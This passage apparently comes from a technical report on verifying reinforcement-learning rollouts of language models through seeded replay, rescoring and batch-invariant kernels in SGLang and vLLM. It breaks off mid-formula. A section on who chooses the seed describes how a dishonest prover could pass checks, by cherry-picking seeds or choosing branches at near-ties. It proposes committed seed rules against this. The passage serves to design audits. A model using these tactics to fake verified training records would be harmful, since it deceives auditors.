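Suppose token A beats token B by 0.01 in the original run. In the replay, a different batch size or GPU raises B's logit by 0.02, and B wins by 0.01. The seed and every noise value are the same in both runs, so only the numerical difference changes the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats seeding as a remedy for sampling randomness only, and deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving as the remedy for numerical differences.

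Fixing the seed still removes most of the disagreement. If A and B are the only candidates, the shift raises B's chance of being chosen from 49.5 to 50 percent. Raising B's logit can never switch the choice from B to A, so with the same noise the choice changes in 0.5 percent of draws. With fresh noise, the two runs would choose different tokens about half the time.

The seed also helps with rescoring, because the verifier can add the same noise to the recomputed logits and check whether the recorded token has the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues base their Token-DiFR test on this. They generated texts with three models on different GPUs, GPU counts and inference software, then compared every recorded token with the one a single reference setup chose. With the right seed, 95 to 100 percent of the tokens matched, and for the two 8-billion-parameter models the rate was about 99 percent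 in every honest setup. With a wrong seed, 76 to 85 percent still matched, since many tokens are so probable that the noise hardly matters, so the evidence for a particular seed comes from the minority of positions where the model was uncertain.

At a match rate of 99 percent, a 500-token rollout still has about five mismatches, and regeneration would fail at the first one.

### Cut-offs, draft models and mixed batches

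Engines often exclude improbable tokens before they sample. Top-k keeps the k tokens with the largest logits. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both are hard cut-offs, so a tiny numerical change can remove a token.

For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35, 0.03 and 0.02, and top-p is 0.95. The first two add up to exactly 0.95, so the engine excludes the third. If rounding lowers their sum to 0.9499 in the replay, the third token becomes eligible and is drawn about 3 percent of the time. Without a cut-off, a smaller numerical error makes a changed choice less likely. At the edge of a cut-off, an error in the last digit has the same effect as a much larger one.

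Karvonen and colleagues found that the verifier's cut-offs excluded between 0.01 and 0.24 percent of the recorded tokens in the honest setups they tested. They count each excluded token as a large but limited discrepancy, whereas a naive verifier would conclude that the declared model could not have produced it.

Filtering can also change which sampling code runs. vLLM includes a faster sampler for top-k and top-p that avoids sorting the vocabulary, but its results are only statistically equivalent to those of the standard sampler, and it doesn't support a seed per request. If any request in a batch has a seed, vLLM switches the whole batch to the standard sampler. vLLM also generates the noise differently on CPUs than on GPUs, and developers can choose noise with 64-bit precision. A record therefore needs the sampler's version and settings as well as the seed.

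Speculative decoding complicates replay further. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel, which often makes generation two to three times as fast. In the original algorithm, the engine accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, q/p), where p is the token's probability under the draft model and q is its probability under the large model. After a rejection, the engine samples a replacement from an adjusted distribution. If it accepts every proposal, it samples one extra token from the large model.

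Over many samples, speculative decoding gives the same distribution as the large model alone, but each individual text now depends on the rounding in both models. Suppose the small model gives a proposed token a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.4. The engine accepts the token if a uniform random number is below 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so it accepts on a draw of 0.7999. If rounding lowers the large model's probability to 0.3999, the limit falls to 0.7998 and the engine rejects the token on the same draw. The rejection also changes which random values the engine uses next. Karvonen and colleagues outline, but did not test, a check in which the engine records whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or an extra token, and the verifier runs both models. In SGLang, seeds work with speculative decoding only when the deterministic mode is on.

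Even in that mode, rollouts can change when requests in a batch use different sampling settings. In tests of their serving system Detent, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded rollouts changed in all 20 test cells where one other request in the batch used temperature 0 or top-p, but not when every request used plain temperature sampling. They don't explain why, but the engine may pick its sampling code for the batch as a whole, as vLLM does when a seeded request is present.

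Detent avoids the problem by refusing any request that doesn't use seeded temperature sampling. This restriction should cause little trouble in a training run, where all rollouts normally share the same settings. But developers also test the model at intervals, often at temperature 0, and sending those test questions to the same server could change the rollouts in progress.

### Who chooses the seed

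Karvonen and colleagues designed their test mainly for customers who buy inference from a provider. The customer sends a seed with each request, so the provider cannot choose a convenient one. In a reinforcement-learning run, the developer is both the customer and the provider, so it chooses the seed itself.

A prover who can choose the seeds can still generate a thousand answers, pick eight, and record the seeds that produced them, and all eight would regenerate perfectly.

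The rarer the desired answers are, the more generation this trick requires. If one answer in ten has the right feature, finding eight takes about 80 attempts, ten times as many as an honest prover would need. If one in a thousand has it, finding eight takes about 8,000. Over a whole run, the extra generation would probably show up in the developer's compute use, but a prover who manipulates only a few training steps could manage it.

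To prevent this, the prover and verifier can agree on a rule before the run that determines every seed, such as

seed = H(r, training step, prompt number, answer number),

where H is a hash function and r is one random value for the whole run. INTELLECT-2 used a similar rule to assign problems to its volunteers. Including the step, prompt and answer numbers also keeps rollouts from sharing noise.

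The rule must fix the prompts and their order as well as the seed, because adding a single space to a prompt changes the logits and would let the prover get a new answer under the same seed. If the prover generated sixteen answers and kept eight, gaps in the answer numbers would reveal it. Developers sometimes discard rollouts for good reasons, however, so the declaration should specify in advance when they may do so. After a crash, the run should continue with the same r; otherwise the prover could keep restarting it until the results look right.

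The timing of r also matters, because a prover who knows it early could try slightly different starting weights or prompt lists until the first rollouts turn out as desired. It is safer to generate r only after the prover has published hashes of the starting weights, the prompts and the sampling settings. For instance, r could be derived from a later block on a public ledger, as *SciCheck* does when it selects segments to recheck. From then on, each new set of weights must come from an update the verifier can recompute.

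## How one changed token becomes a different training step

With a fixed seed, most rounding differences don't change the text, because they can change which token is chosen only when two candidates are nearly tied. But a single changed token can give the rollout a different ending and a different reward, and the trainer then computes a different weight update.

### Near-ties

Yuan and colleagues recorded a tie of this kind at temperature 0. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same prompt, the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 percent, and the model wrote "have". The logit of "know" probably moved by a single rounding step, even though its probability shifted by three percentage points. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly the distance between neighboring bfloat16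 numbers from 16 to 32.

At most positions the model is too sure of the next token for small numerical differences to change it. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other prompts, using four models and four types of NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The logits varied by similar amounts at every position, but probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied far more than those near 0 or 1. This is because a small change Δz in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)Δz. If Δz is 0.02, the probability changes by 0.5 percentage points at p = 0.5, but by only 0.02 points at p = 0.99.

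Models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters varied by similar amounts, so size alone doesn't make a model more reproducible. Long texts with many plausible choices of next token are most at risk of diverging. Reasoning models write such texts, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' two most likely next tokens often have very close probabilities.

The two groups got opposite results for batch size. Fu and colleagues saw more variation as batches grew from 2 to 16 prompts, while Yuan and colleagues, comparing batches of 8, 16 and 32, saw more in the smaller ones. Both results may be right, because Fu's group ran each prompt with other prompts on a single GPU, while Yuan's compared different GPU counts at each batch size. A verifier therefore can't assume that small batches vary less.

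### The odds of an exact copy

Regeneration succeeds only if every token comes out the same. If each token changes with probability p, independently of the others, a rollout of n tokens regenerates exactly with probability

(1 − p)^n.

At p = 0.001, the chance of regenerating a rollout exactly is about 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent for 10,000. For a 10,000-token rollout to have a 90 percent chance, p would have to fall to about one in 95,000. For a training step with 4,000 such rollouts to have the same chance, p would have to fall to one in 380 million. Exact regeneration at this scale therefore requires identical logits in practice, not just less noise.

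The formula is only approximate, because changes cluster at near-ties. Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long, about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". If changes were equally likely at every token, nearly every altered text would have branched off at a different place, producing hundreds of different texts. A few shared forks could produce 80, since seven forks with two branches each allow 128 combinations.

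The most common text appeared 78 times, so two texts drawn at random from the thousand would match at most 8 percent of the time. A p of 0.0025 or more would give a match rate that low.

Differences between rollouts also make the formula inaccurate. Suppose half of all rollouts contain no near-ties and the other half have p = 0.002. At the average p of 0.001, the formula predicts almost no exact matches at 10,000 tokens, but half of the rollouts would match. Repeated attempts are also not independent. If the kernels are deterministic, a verifier who repeats a failed replay with the same batch sizes will get the same wrong text.

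After the first changed token, the model predicts every later token from a different text. Gond and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests with Llama-3.1-8B, first one request at a time and then under a load of six requests per second. The two outputs for a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. But once they differed, the next run of matching tokens had a length close to zero for most requests. This measure somewhat overstates the change in content because it compares tokens by position. If one output has an extra word, the tokens after it can count as different even where the wording agrees.

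### From different words to different answers

Different text often leads to the same final answer. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, through SGLang at temperature 0, sending them eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the load altered the text of 790 responses but the final answer in only 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, it altered the text of 484 responses and the final answer in 16. In SGLang's deterministic mode, no text changed.

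The Qwen model's accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent at the three loads, a difference of four problems, because gains and losses on individual problems mostly canceled out. A developer who only wants to know how good the model is can ignore these changes, but a verifier can't, because the trainer uses individual rewards, which can differ even when the average is the same.

GSM8K is easy for these models, and its solutions are short. Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size using harder tests and longer texts. The table gives the standard deviation across these setups for accuracy, in percentage points, and answer length, in tokens. FP16 is a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits, three more than bfloat16.

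| Model and test | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 points; 9,190 tokens | 5.74; 5,990 | 0; 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04; 2,774 | 1.12; 2,090 | 0.12; 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71; 211 | 0; 48 | 0; 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83; 53 | 0.36; 15 | 0; 0 |

The 9.15-point variation in accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME 2024 has only 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. The variation in length was large on both tests. The DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning and could use up to 32,768 tokens, gave answers that varied by thousands of tokens. The Qwen model, which doesn't reason at length and had a limit of 2,048 tokens, varied far less.

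More precise arithmetic prevents most of these changes because it shrinks the rounding differences, so fewer near-ties are close enough to flip. Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights in bfloat16 but computing in FP32. This used 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of problems with diverging answers below 3.4 percent. That share is still far too high to regenerate a whole training step exactly.

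Agents are the hardest case because a changed word can change a command, whose output then becomes part of the text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents to fix real software bugs. With one of its two agent programs, the typical pair of runs at temperature 0 first differed at token 32 for Qwen3-32B and at token 56 for DeepSWE-preview, a version of that model trained for coding.

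A one-token difference can change whether a run succeeds. In one pair of runs, the task was to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Neither run had called a tool before they diverged, so the difference must have come from the inference engine, not the environment.

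The overall scores varied too. In ten runs at temperature 0 with the other agent program, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8 and 25.2 percent of the tasks. The scores varied at least as much as they did at the model's usual temperature. Rounding may not explain all of this variation, since differences in how the tools ran may have contributed.

### From a changed reward to new weights

The trainer converts each reward into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly a rollout pushes the weights and in which direction. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training program, gives the usual formula:

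A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose a prompt has four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Now suppose that in the replay, the fourth rollout goes wrong after a near-tie and fails. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43.

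| Rollout | Recorded reward | Recorded advantage | Reward in replay | Advantage in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The first three rollouts replayed perfectly, but their advantages changed. The fourth rollout's advantage switched sign, so training now makes its text less likely. As *OR Else* (2026) explains, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a response, so the switch affects thousands of tokens. If the first rollout had also failed, all four advantages would have been zero.

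The exact advantages depend on calculation details that a record has to include. The table uses the standard deviation defined in *C-MORAL* (2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts, G. PyTorch's standard deviation function divides by G − 1 by default, which gives advantages of ±0.87 before the change, and +1.5 and −0.5 after it. Hugging Face's trainer can also skip the division by the standard deviation, which gives ±0.5 before, and +0.75 and −0.25 after. Another option computes the standard deviation over the whole batch, so one changed reward slightly changes the advantages for every prompt in the step.

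Changed rewards may be fairly common. In the GSM8K experiment, 2.5 percent of the Qwen model's results changed with the load. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one changed result about 18 percent of the time. This is only a rough estimate for rewards, because a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer, which leaves the reward at 0. But reinforcement learning gets its signal from problems the model solves only some of the time, where a changed text is probably more likely to change the outcome than on GSM8K.

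The update changes even if every reward stays the same. The gradient, which specifies how to adjust each weight, is a sum of terms from every token of every rollout, and the altered text contributes different terms. A change in one rollout's length can also affect the others, because Hugging Face's trainer divides the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, by the total number of tokens in the group. If four rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and one grows to 2,000 in the replay, the total rises from 4,000 to 5,000, and every token in the other three counts 20 percent less.

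From this point on, the replay has different weights from the original run. The optimizer's running averages carry the difference into later updates, and all later rollouts have slightly different logits, which can change the outcome of more near-ties. How far the two runs drift apart is uncertain. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in a neural network's training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, which may make it less sensitive. But changed weights also change the data it trains on, a feedback loop that training on a fixed dataset lacks.

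A verifier can't solve this problem by repeating the whole run and comparing final scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about five percentage points between reinforcement-learning runs that differed only in their seeds. With that much variation, detecting a difference of five points takes 16 runs in each group, and detecting a difference of two points takes about 99. Rounding alone may cause less variation, because runs with the same seeds still share their prompts and sampling noise. Even so, few verifiers could run enough repetitions to detect a modest manipulation.

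Checking one step at a time is more practical, with each check starting from the recorded weights and rollouts. A mismatch in one step then doesn't affect the next.

### Why rescoring stays on track

Rescoring applies the same idea to single tokens, since every prediction starts from the recorded text. Rounding differences still pass from earlier positions to later ones through the key-value cache, but they usually stay small because the text is the same.

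The gain for long rollouts is large. With p = 0.001 and 10,000 tokens, a regenerated text diverges from the original after about 1,000 tokens on average, and the remaining 9,000 provide almost no evidence. If the verifier instead rescores the rollout and uses the seed to work out which token the sampler should have chosen at each position, it can compare all 10,000 positions and expect about ten scattered mismatches.

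Rescoring also takes less GPU time than generation. Karvonen and colleagues say that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode, while Gond and colleagues describe prefill as 10 to 100 times as efficient. The advantage probably depends on how well the original generation used the GPU, since decoding in large batches wastes much less of its capacity.

Without the seed, however, rescoring doesn't show that the sampler chose the recorded tokens. Suppose a token has a recorded probability of 20 percent and the verifier also computes 20 percent. The match confirms the probability the model assigned, but the record would look the same if a prover had inserted the token by hand. Checks that compare the model's internal values have the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model on it, and get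 a perfect score. In their terms, such a check proves "reconstructability" and not that the model generated the text.

An honest mistake can escape a logprob comparison in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that kept Anthropic's inference service from sampling the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The model's logits could have been correct the whole time, in which case comparing logprobs would have found nothing wrong. A verifier might still have noticed that the chosen tokens were too improbable on average.

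That kind of statistical check is much weaker against a prover who changes only a few plausible tokens. At a fork like the one in the Django task, a prover could choose the branch that leads to the reward it wants, and every logprob would still match. Rescoring also takes the recorded tool results as given, so it can't show whether the tools returned them. Adding the seeded noise to the recomputed logits exposes most hand-picked tokens, but not those at near-ties, where an honest run could have produced either token.

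## Kernels that give the same bits in any batch

If the verifier's logits match the prover's in every bit, near-ties no longer matter, because the same noise always gives the same token. On a busy server, the direct way to get identical logits is to replace every kernel whose order of addition depends on the batch with one whose order does not. Thinking Machines Lab released a library of these replacement kernels with its 2025 article, and the developers of SGLang and vLLM soon added modes based on the same idea. The prover has to use these kernels during the training run itself, because a verifier who switches them on only for the replay changes the order of addition again and will probably not match the record.

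Many operations apply a function to each number separately. They involve no sums, and PyTorch's kernels for them are already batch-invariant, so they need no new ones. The operations that add up long lists of numbers are, in increasing order of difficulty to fix, normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

### Normalization with one core per row

RMSNorm, a common normalization layer, rescales the numbers that represent each token. For a token with values x_1 to x_n and learned weights w_1 to w_n, it computes

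y_i = w_i · x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n).

The kernel adds n squares for each token, and n is often several thousand. In the batch-invariant version, a single core adds a token's whole row, always in the same order. If there are more rows than cores, each core works through several rows in turn, which doesn't affect any row's sum.

A kernel that assigns each row to a single core is slower on small batches. Eight rows use only eight of an H100's 132 cores, whereas an ordinary kernel might split each row among several. Thinking Machines Lab considers this tolerable because a small batch finishes quickly anyway. A kernel can instead split every row the same way at every batch size, which speeds up small batches but adds work to large ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a kernel still computes partial sums and combines them in an extra step, even when there are enough rows to fill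 the GPU without splitting.

### Matrix multiplication with one configuration

An ordinary library changes the tile size, the tensor-core instruction and the use of split-K with the batch size. The kernel from Thinking Machines Lab uses one configuration for every batch size. Each core computes a tile of the output and does all the additions for that tile itself.

The fixed instruction wastes work on small batches. If it processes 256 rows at a time and the batch has 32, seven eighths of the arithmetic is done on padding. Larger batches can also leave tiles partly empty. With tiles 128 rows high, a batch of 129 rows takes as many tiles as a batch of 256, whereas an ordinary library could switch to smaller tiles. Giving up split-K matters less, because split-K helps most when the batch and the output width are both small, and language models usually have wide outputs.

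The kernel was about 20 percent slower than cuBLAS overall, but its developers hadn't optimized it. Better engineering seems to remove most of this loss. *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing cuBLAS throughout with DeepSeek's own library, DeepGEMM, and dropping split-K in most cases. It reports that other optimizations match or beat split-K in most major scenarios, but gives no timings. Xin and colleagues replayed the matrix multiplications from their serving tests and found that DeepGEMM took 0.99 times as long as cuBLAS with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1.02 times as long with Llama-3.1-70B.

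A few matrix multiplications have such a narrow output that splitting the sums is hard to avoid. One layer type in DeepSeek-V4 produces only 24 numbers per token. For very small batches, its kernel stores each partial sum separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order. The result is deterministic, but it is batch-invariant only if the sum is split the same way at every batch size. vLLM handles a similar case in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small matrices to a model, by always splitting the sum into eight parts.

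### Attention with parts of a fixed size

An attention kernel needs the same data layout however much of a text is already cached. Processing cached and new tokens separately changes how the kernel groups its additions, so the solution is to write the new tokens' entries into the key-value cache before attention starts. The kernel then reads all the tokens as one continuous series.

The attention kernel also has to split long texts at the same places in every batch. Attention depends on splitting more than matrix multiplication does, because a few long requests would otherwise leave most of the GPU idle during decode.

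An ordinary kernel calculates how many parts it needs to fill the GPU and divides the text evenly. Always using four parts would not make the kernel invariant. When the engine prefills a 1,000-token text, the four parts have 250 tokens each, and the sum for token 500 covers two of them. When it decodes token 500, the text is only 500 tokens long, so the sum covers four parts of 125.

Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of each part and lets the number of parts vary. With parts of 256 tokens, 1,000 tokens make three full parts and one of 232, and the boundaries fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768 whether the engine is prefilling or decoding. However, the kernel can no longer adapt the parts to the load, so a size that suits a nearly empty server creates needless partial sums on a full one.

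LMSYS went further for FlashAttention-3 in SGLang and set the number of parts to one, which is simple and invariant but rules out splitting. Xin and colleagues note that splitting matters most for agents, whose contexts grow long, and at the end of a training step, when only a few unfinished rollouts remain.

DeepSeek's developers also gave up ordinary splitting, which left the work uneven across cores. If 132 cores receive 140 equal pieces of attention work, they process 132 together, and then eight cores process the rest while 124 wait. DeepSeek therefore uses one kernel for the full rounds, with one core per text, and another for the incomplete last round, with several cores per text. Both kernels add the numbers in the same order, so a text gets the same bits from either.

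The engine must cut prompts into chunks only at part boundaries. In deterministic mode, SGLang does this by cutting only at multiples of the part size. In the earlier example of two 6,000-token prompts, with parts of 2,048 tokens, the first chunk takes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt instead of 2,192 and leaves 144 places empty.

Mistakes in such code are easy to miss, because a batch-dependent kernel passes any test that repeats the same batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* describes a kernel in which the batch size affected the number of parts through two intermediate variables. The paper makes batch invariance an acceptance test for kernels that language models write.

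### The deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM

LMSYS announced SGLang's deterministic mode in September 2025. vLLM had basic support a month later, according to its *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a list of remaining work. A developer turns on either mode with a single setting. The table shows what each mode changed in the 2026 versions that Xin and colleagues tested, both running FlashAttention-3. NCCL is NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs.

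| Operation | Normal mode | SGLang, deterministic | vLLM, batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | number of parts depends on the batch | one part | one part |
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS, kernel depends on the shape | DeepGEMM | custom kernel for the main layers, cuBLAS without split-K |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | settings for the nearest token count | one configuration | one configuration |
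| All-reduce | algorithm depends on the data size | NCCL's tree algorithm | NCCL's tree algorithm, one channel |

Both modes passed every applicable cell of the test that the stock engines had failed, as well as nine harder cells that ran the request alongside as many as 32 others. LMSYS ran its own tests with three attention libraries, and with each library, every prompt gave the same output in all 50 trials.

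The early versions had narrow limits. SGLang's mode supported only dense models (those without separate experts) on one or two GPUs. An earlier edition of vLLM's *batch invariance* page required an H100 or newer. Support is now much wider:

- **vLLM** runs the mode on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward, on AMD Instinct GPUs and on Intel GPUs, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the current documentation. The models its developers tested include DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models. They still label the feature a beta.
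- **SGLang** supports NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. SGLang documents chunked prefill, seeded sampling and CUDA graphs (recorded series of kernel launches that the GPU can repeat with little overhead) for the three most common attention libraries. Prefix caching works with FlashAttention-3 and Triton but not with FlashInfer. That matters for GRPO, where all the answers in a group share a prompt.

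Some gaps remain, such as in vLLM, where an all-reduce whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes can switch algorithms when the batch size changes. This affects none of the tested models.

Other failures appear only on particular hardware. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 describes a vLLM test that required the same text at temperature 0 with and without speculative decoding. The large model processed four tokens at a time in one run and one in the other, so the test effectively compared two batch sizes. It failed intermittently on L4 GPUs even with batch invariance turned on. A follow-up issue connects such failures on pre-H100 GPUs to PyTorch's compiler and CUDA graphs. vLLM now lists GPUs of this generation as supported, but a prover would be wise to test its own setup before promising exact replay.

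### One addition tree for any number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't help if the verifier splits each layer over a different number of GPUs than the rollout used, because the number of subtotals changes. Zhang and colleagues solve this with tree-based invariant kernels, which use one pattern of additions within and across GPUs.

Suppose a sum consists of eight partial products, a to h. On one GPU, an ordinary kernel adds them from left to right. On two GPUs, one adds a to d, the other adds e to h, and all-reduce combines the subtotals, which changes the rounding. The tree-based kernel always computes

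((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)).

With two GPUs, each computes one of the outer brackets, and with four, each computes one pair. The additions are the same in every case, but they are split differently among the GPUs. Zhang and colleagues prove this when the number of GPUs is a power of two and the products divide evenly among them.

Within a GPU, the method works like carrying digits in binary addition. The kernel holds a partial sum at each level of the tree. When a second sum arrives at the same level, the kernel adds the two and moves the result up a level. If the number of products isn't a power of two, the kernel first combines them in small groups. For example, a layer with 24 products could add them in threes, leaving eight sums for the tree. To add across GPUs, Zhang and colleagues had to write their own all-reduce, because NCCL's tree algorithm arranges only servers in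 a tree and adds in a chain within each server.

They tested the kernels with seeded sampling on one, two, four and eight GPUs, using three batch sizes on each. For Qwen3-8B on the AIME 2024 problems, the 12 combinations gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels and exactly one with the tree added. The 7.87 is close to the maximum of eight that one would expect. One and two GPUs each gave a single output across all three batch sizes, while four and eight GPUs could each give up to three because the older all-reduce still depended on the batch.

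The tree needs several running totals where an ordinary kernel needs one, so it moves more data. In bfloat16, the matrix kernel reached 63 percent of cuBLAS's speed on large batches, but only some of a model's layers need it. On four GPUs, batch-invariant kernels made Qwen3-8B 10 to 33 percent slower than normal, and the tree added another 5 to 30 percentage points, for a total slowdown of 22 to 63 percent.

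This version was also less flexible. Zhang and colleagues disabled prefix caching and CUDA graphs, and they found that vLLM's chunking could still change the output when memory was tight. For one setup with a 32-billion-parameter model, they had to process one request at a time. The experiment shows that outputs can match bit for bit across different numbers of GPUs, but a large training run would need a more complete implementation.

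### What the modes cost

Later sources put the slowdown from batch-invariant inference at about 20, 34 or 61.5 percent, but these figures come from different comparisons. In its main speed test, Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-8B generate 1,000 texts of 90 to 110 tokens on one GPU. Default vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

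| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| about 20 percent | one matrix multiplication kernel with cuBLAS |
| 112 percent | 55 seconds with 26, the first deterministic version with default vLLM |
| 61.5 percent | 42 seconds with 26, the improved version with default vLLM |
| 34.35 percent | SGLang's deterministic mode with its normal mode, averaged over six tests by LMSYS |

Cankaya puts the throughput loss at about 20 percent, but that figure fits only the single kernel. Taking 42 seconds instead of 26 reduces throughput by 38 percent.

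The tests behind the 61.5 percent and 34.35 percent slowdowns used different engines and very different text lengths, though LMSYS presents its lower figure as an improvement. LMSYS's average also leaves out the Triton attention library, which was slower, and including it raises the figure to 39 percent. The 2.8-fold speedup LMSYS claims comes from adding CUDA graphs to the deterministic mode, so it doesn't measure how much determinism slows the engine.

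Even within one set of tests, a smaller percentage slowdown doesn't always mean a faster deterministic run. For the longest texts, deterministic mode slowed FlashInfer by 24 percent and FlashAttention-3 by 36 percent. Because FlashInfer was slower to begin with, its deterministic run still took 3 percent longer than FlashAttention-3's.

More recent measurements cover a wider range. *BlockLock* (2026), which proposes a rival method, includes a measurement for vLLM with small batches. The ratios below compare each deterministic mode with the same engine's normal mode.

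| Test | Engine | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS: Qwen3-8B, one H200 | SGLang | total time for 256 requests | 1.24–1.55 |
| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, four H20s | SGLang | total time for a batch of 64 | 1.10–1.33 |
| *BlockLock*: Qwen3-8B and 14B, batches of four | vLLM | latency | more than 2 |
| Xin and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | SGLang | median latency | 1.39–1.49 |
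| Xin and colleagues: Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | SGLang | latency per output token | 1.59–6.34 |
| Xin and colleagues: same models and GPUs | vLLM | latency per output token | 2.83–10.3 |

The highest ratios partly reflect waiting time. Xin and colleagues based the loads on what the stock engine could handle. If a stock server can process ten requests per second and a deterministic one only six, ten arrivals per second add four requests to the deterministic server's queue every second, and latency keeps rising throughout the test. The queue was still growing in the runs where the deterministic modes fell furthest behind Detent, the group's own system. In further tests on two workloads, they adjusted the load to each system's own capacity, and the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

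Throughput matters more than latency for rollouts, since the trainer mostly has to wait for the whole batch, and the slowdown in throughput is smaller. Xin and colleagues report Detent's throughput on seeded rollouts relative to both stock SGLang and SGLang's deterministic mode. Dividing one ratio by the other shows that deterministic mode reached about 80 percent of stock throughput for Llama-3.1-8B and about 65 percent for the two larger models, so generation took about 1.25 to 1.55 times as long. They give no such figure for vLLM.

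Gond and colleagues object that a single request for deterministic output forces every request in the batch onto the slow kernels. In their example, throughput fell by 56 percent to about 415 tokens per second. The objection is serious for a public service where only some customers want deterministic output, but it hardly matters in a training run, where the verifier wants every rollout to be replayable.

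DeepSeek's developers describe the overhead of their kernels as minimal overall and negligible for attention during decode. Their technical report gives no measurements, and the kernels suit DeepSeek's own model architecture. The claim is still plausible, because Xin and colleagues found almost no overhead for DeepGEMM. SGLang's deterministic mode already uses DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, so most of that mode's remaining overhead probably comes from unsplit attention, all-reduce and the fixed expert settings.

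These figures also go out of date quickly. In one offline test, SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast on a 2026 version as on an older one. vLLM's current documentation describes an all-reduce that looks faster than the one Xin and colleagues tested, so vLLM's slowdown on several GPUs may have shrunk too.

### Conditions that still have to match

A batch-invariant kernel can give different bits on another GPU model. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit on many kinds of hardware, distinguishes determinism on one machine from reproducibility across machines. *EigenAI* (2026) handles hardware differences by requiring a single GPU architecture.

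A verifier can run into this problem without changing any settings. If the user doesn't name an attention library, SGLang's deterministic mode picks FlashAttention-3 on an H100 but FlashInfer or Triton on the newer Blackwell GPUs. If the prover uses one kind of GPU and the verifier uses the other, they would run different kernels even though both are in deterministic mode.

A kernel can give the same bits on different GPU models, at least for matrix multiplication. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents one, called ReproFuse, that gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases, which included prefill and decode sizes and both bfloat16 and FP32 weights. The kernel was also batch-invariant at every batch size tested, up to 64. Replaying a whole model exactly on different GPUs would also require bit-identical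 results from attention, normalization and functions such as exponentials.

Thinking Machines Lab explicitly excludes new hardware and PyTorch versions from its guarantee, so the record has to include the software versions even when every kernel is batch-invariant.

Quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, can bring the batch back in through the arithmetic itself. *Quantamination* (2026) gives the formula for a common 8-bit integer method. It sets the distance between neighboring values to

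α = (max(X) − min(X)) / 255,

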